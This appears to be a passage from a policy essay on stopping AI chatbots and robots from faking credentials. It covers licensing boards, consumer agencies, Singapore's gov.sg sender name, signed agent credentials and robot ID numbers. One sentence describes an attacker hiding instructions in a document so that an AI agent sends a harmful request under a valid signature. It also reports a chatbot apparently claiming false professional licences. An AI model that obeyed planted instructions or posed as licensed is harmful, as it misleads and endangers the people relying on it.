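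Foreign operators create a similar problem, because a court order has little effect on a company with no staff or assets in the country. Regulators can instead pressure businesses that do have a local presence, such as app stores, messaging services and payment companies. This can work quickly, but it also gives those businesses a reason to block lawful services whenever they are unsure whether a service is lawful.

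### Which enforcer should act?

| Enforcer | Speed | Expertise | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing board | Months to investigate, longer in court | Knows the profession and its register | Protecting patients, and sometimes its own profession |
| Consumer agency | Often slow, but faster with a specific rule | Deceptive business practices | Cases with many victims or large losses |
| Private lawsuit | Usually begins after harm, and may take years | Depends on lawyers and hired experts | Compensation and legal fees |
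| App store | Can act in days | Software, but not professional licences | Its reputation, but also income from apps |

Licensing boards can settle the most important fact, whether a claimed licence is real, almost immediately by looking up its number. Going to court takes much longer. Pennsylvania's task force on chatbots posing as professionals began work in February 2026, according to White, but there was still no reported ruling in the state's lawsuit by early December. Boards also cover one profession each, so they are poorly suited to policing a platform whose characters include doctors, lawyers and engineers.

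Licensing boards have direct power over professionals who use AI. The California Board of Psychology warns that psychologists who fail to check AI output may face allegations of negligence or of aiding unlicensed practice. So if a clinic has a psychologist supervise its chatbot, the board can discipline the psychologist for failing to check what it produces.

A consumer agency can deal with a whole platform at once, so it is better suited than a licensing board to order a company to change how all its characters answer questions about credentials. It may still need a board's help to check licences. In the United States, state agencies may also face federal opposition. AGG notes that a December 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Older licensing laws that never mention AI may be less exposed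 to such challenges.

Private lawsuits can compensate victims, but they rarely prevent the first injury. The Florida pastor in Law360's report, for example, sued OpenAI after suffering an embolism. It can also be hard to prove that a false title, rather than the advice, caused the harm. According to AGG, another New York bill, S9051, would presume in certain cases involving minors that the chatbot caused the injury unless the company proves otherwise. Such a presumption makes lawsuits easier to win, but companies would sometimes pay for harm they did not cause.

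App stores could remove an app before a court had scheduled a hearing. But they take a share of many apps' income, and they have no special knowledge of who may practise medicine. Character.AI also has a website, so removing its app would not have stopped Emilie.

### What should happen after a violation?

An order to stop is usually the right first remedy. It should set a deadline and require a new audit, with questions the company has not seen. Otherwise the company could block only the exact wording the inspectors used.

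The company should also contact people who received a false licence number and tell them it was invented, because neither a fine nor a filter would help someone who has already delayed seeing a doctor. The company will often have the conversations on record.

Daily penalties give the company a reason to act if it misses the deadline. Under Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act, a platform that ignores an order without reasonable excuse can face a fine of up to S$1 million, plus up to S$100,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* describes a proposal for penalties of up to S$10 million. But even large penalties may have little effect on a company that cannot pay them.

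Robots are simpler in one respect, because an inspector can cover a copied badge or take the machine off the street.

### Singapore's gov.sg

Banning false markers does not help people recognise genuine ones. Since July 2024, Singapore's government agencies have used a single sender name, "gov.sg", for text messages. The Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025) explains that a registry and other safeguards protect the name on SMS. A citizen who gets a text about an unpaid fine can check the sender's name without judging how official the wording sounds, which is useful now that a chatbot can write a flawless official letter.

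The safeguards did not cover Apple's iMessage or Google Messages, whose messages appear alongside SMS and look much the same. Scammers had already exploited this gap using other registered names, with more than 120 cases involving SingPost, the postal company. On 24 November 2025 the police ordered Apple and Google to block or filter accounts that imitated gov.sg or a government agency. The companies also had to hide unknown senders' profile names or make them less prominent than their phone numbers. They had six days to comply and said they would.

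The results are hard to interpret. According to Asia News Network's *At least US$6.6 million lost in Singapore since February to scammers*, cases of scammers impersonating government officials rose from 1,504 in 2024 to 3,363 in 2025, so gov.sg did not prevent an increase in its first full year. In the first half of 2026, losses from these scams fell 31.7% from a year earlier, to S$90.8 million, while losses from all other scams fell by about 13%. Something seems to have worked particularly well against fake officials, but Singapore introduced several measures at around the same time, so we can't tell from these figures how much the orders to Apple and Google contributed.

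Scammers can also avoid the protected name. The police describe callers who pose as phone company or insurance staff, then transfer the victim to a fake official. Other scammers still use iMessage to impersonate couriers. The government plans to test a recognisable number prefix for official calls, but scammers may try to fake that too.

Exceptions weaken the system too. onePA's *Beware of Impersonation Scams* tells people to check that government texts come from gov.sg, but exempts National Service call-ups and emergency services. People may feel they must obey these messages at once, so scammers have good reason to imitate them.

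Reserved web domains work similarly. If a government controls who can register addresses ending in "gov.sg", a chatbot on such an address is probably official. But a scammer can register a similar address with a different ending, and hackers can take over a real government site.

### Signed credentials for software agents

Software agents increasingly deal with other computers on someone's behalf, and computers can check more than a name. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary health insurer, has an agent that asks a hospital's computer for a patient's treatment details. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft internet standard, describe how the hospital could check who sent the request:

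1. Larkfield creates two matching digital keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. Larkfield's agent uses the private key to sign its request. The request includes the web address, the time of signing and an expiry time.
3. The hospital's computer gets the public key from that address.
4. It uses the public key to check the signature. The check fails if the sender did not have the private key or if someone has altered the signed parts of the request. The computer also rejects a signature that has expired.

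A valid signature proves only that the sender had a key published at that address. According to the draft, it gives no information about "who operates the Agent". It also doesn't show that Larkfield is allowed to see this patient's records.

The hospital therefore needs a further check on the agent's authority. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose credentials that let outsiders confirm that they are dealing with an AI agent, whom it acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) adds that every link in the chain of delegation, from the agent back to a trusted source, must be valid. Under the system in *Provable Authority* (2026), the hospital would also check the agent's permission against the organisation's current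 records. If Larkfield had withdrawn the permission that morning, the request would fail even with a valid signature.

Anyone who steals the private key can still sign requests as Larkfield. A fraudster can also register a similar web address and produce valid signatures for it. Someone who observes a genuine request may be able to reuse its signature until it expires, and Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. If the signature covers only the name of the hospital's site, that person could attach it to a different request.

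The agent itself may also misbehave. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that a credential can verify what an agent is but cannot guarantee what it will do. If an attacker hides instructions in a document the agent reads, the agent could send a harmful request with a genuine signature.

These systems will take time to reach the public. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is planning a project on agent identity, but its first phase is limited to agents inside organisations (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which are the most likely to display false markers. NIST was still seeking comments on the project after the first round (*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

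A signature also wouldn't have helped anyone who talked to Emilie unless the app displayed the result of checking it in a way that people understood. For a doctor's title, a medical board would have to issue the credential, because a signature from the chatbot's own company wouldn't prove that the chatbot had a licence.

### Number plates for robots

The simplest proof of a robot's authority is a visible number that anyone can look up. Washington, D.C., already requires something similar for delivery robots on pavements. According to *Personal Delivery Devices*, from the city's transport department (DDOT), each robot should have a clearly visible serial number and display its operator's contact details. Someone who sees a robot driving dangerously can report the time, place and number to the company, or contact the city. The companies also need permits. Two more permits in July brought the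 number of permitted companies to three, according to DDOT's *District Department of Transportation Issues Two Additional Permits for Personal Delivery Devices* (2026).

China is building a much larger register. The Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes a 29-character code for every humanoid robot. Two characters identify the country, four the company, six the model and 17 the individual machine. More than 28,000 robots have codes, according to The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code*, and the system records details such as joint wear and battery status.

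That would help investigators trace a faulty robot, but none of the code's four parts identifies who is using the robot or what authority it has. The code's 29 characters would also be impossible to read from a moving bicycle. A police robot needs a short number on its body and a public entry that names the police force, describes the robot's powers and shows where it normally works.

Suppose a shopper looks up the number on the imaginary car-park robot. If the entry lists a private security firm, she knows that the police badge is false. If there is no entry, she should be suspicious. But if the firm has copied a real police robot's number, she will see a genuine entry, and only the location or photograph might reveal the fraud. She would also have to stop and use her phone while the robot is ordering her to leave. Most people probably wouldn't do that, so inspectors would have to check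 the numbers of robots on patrol.
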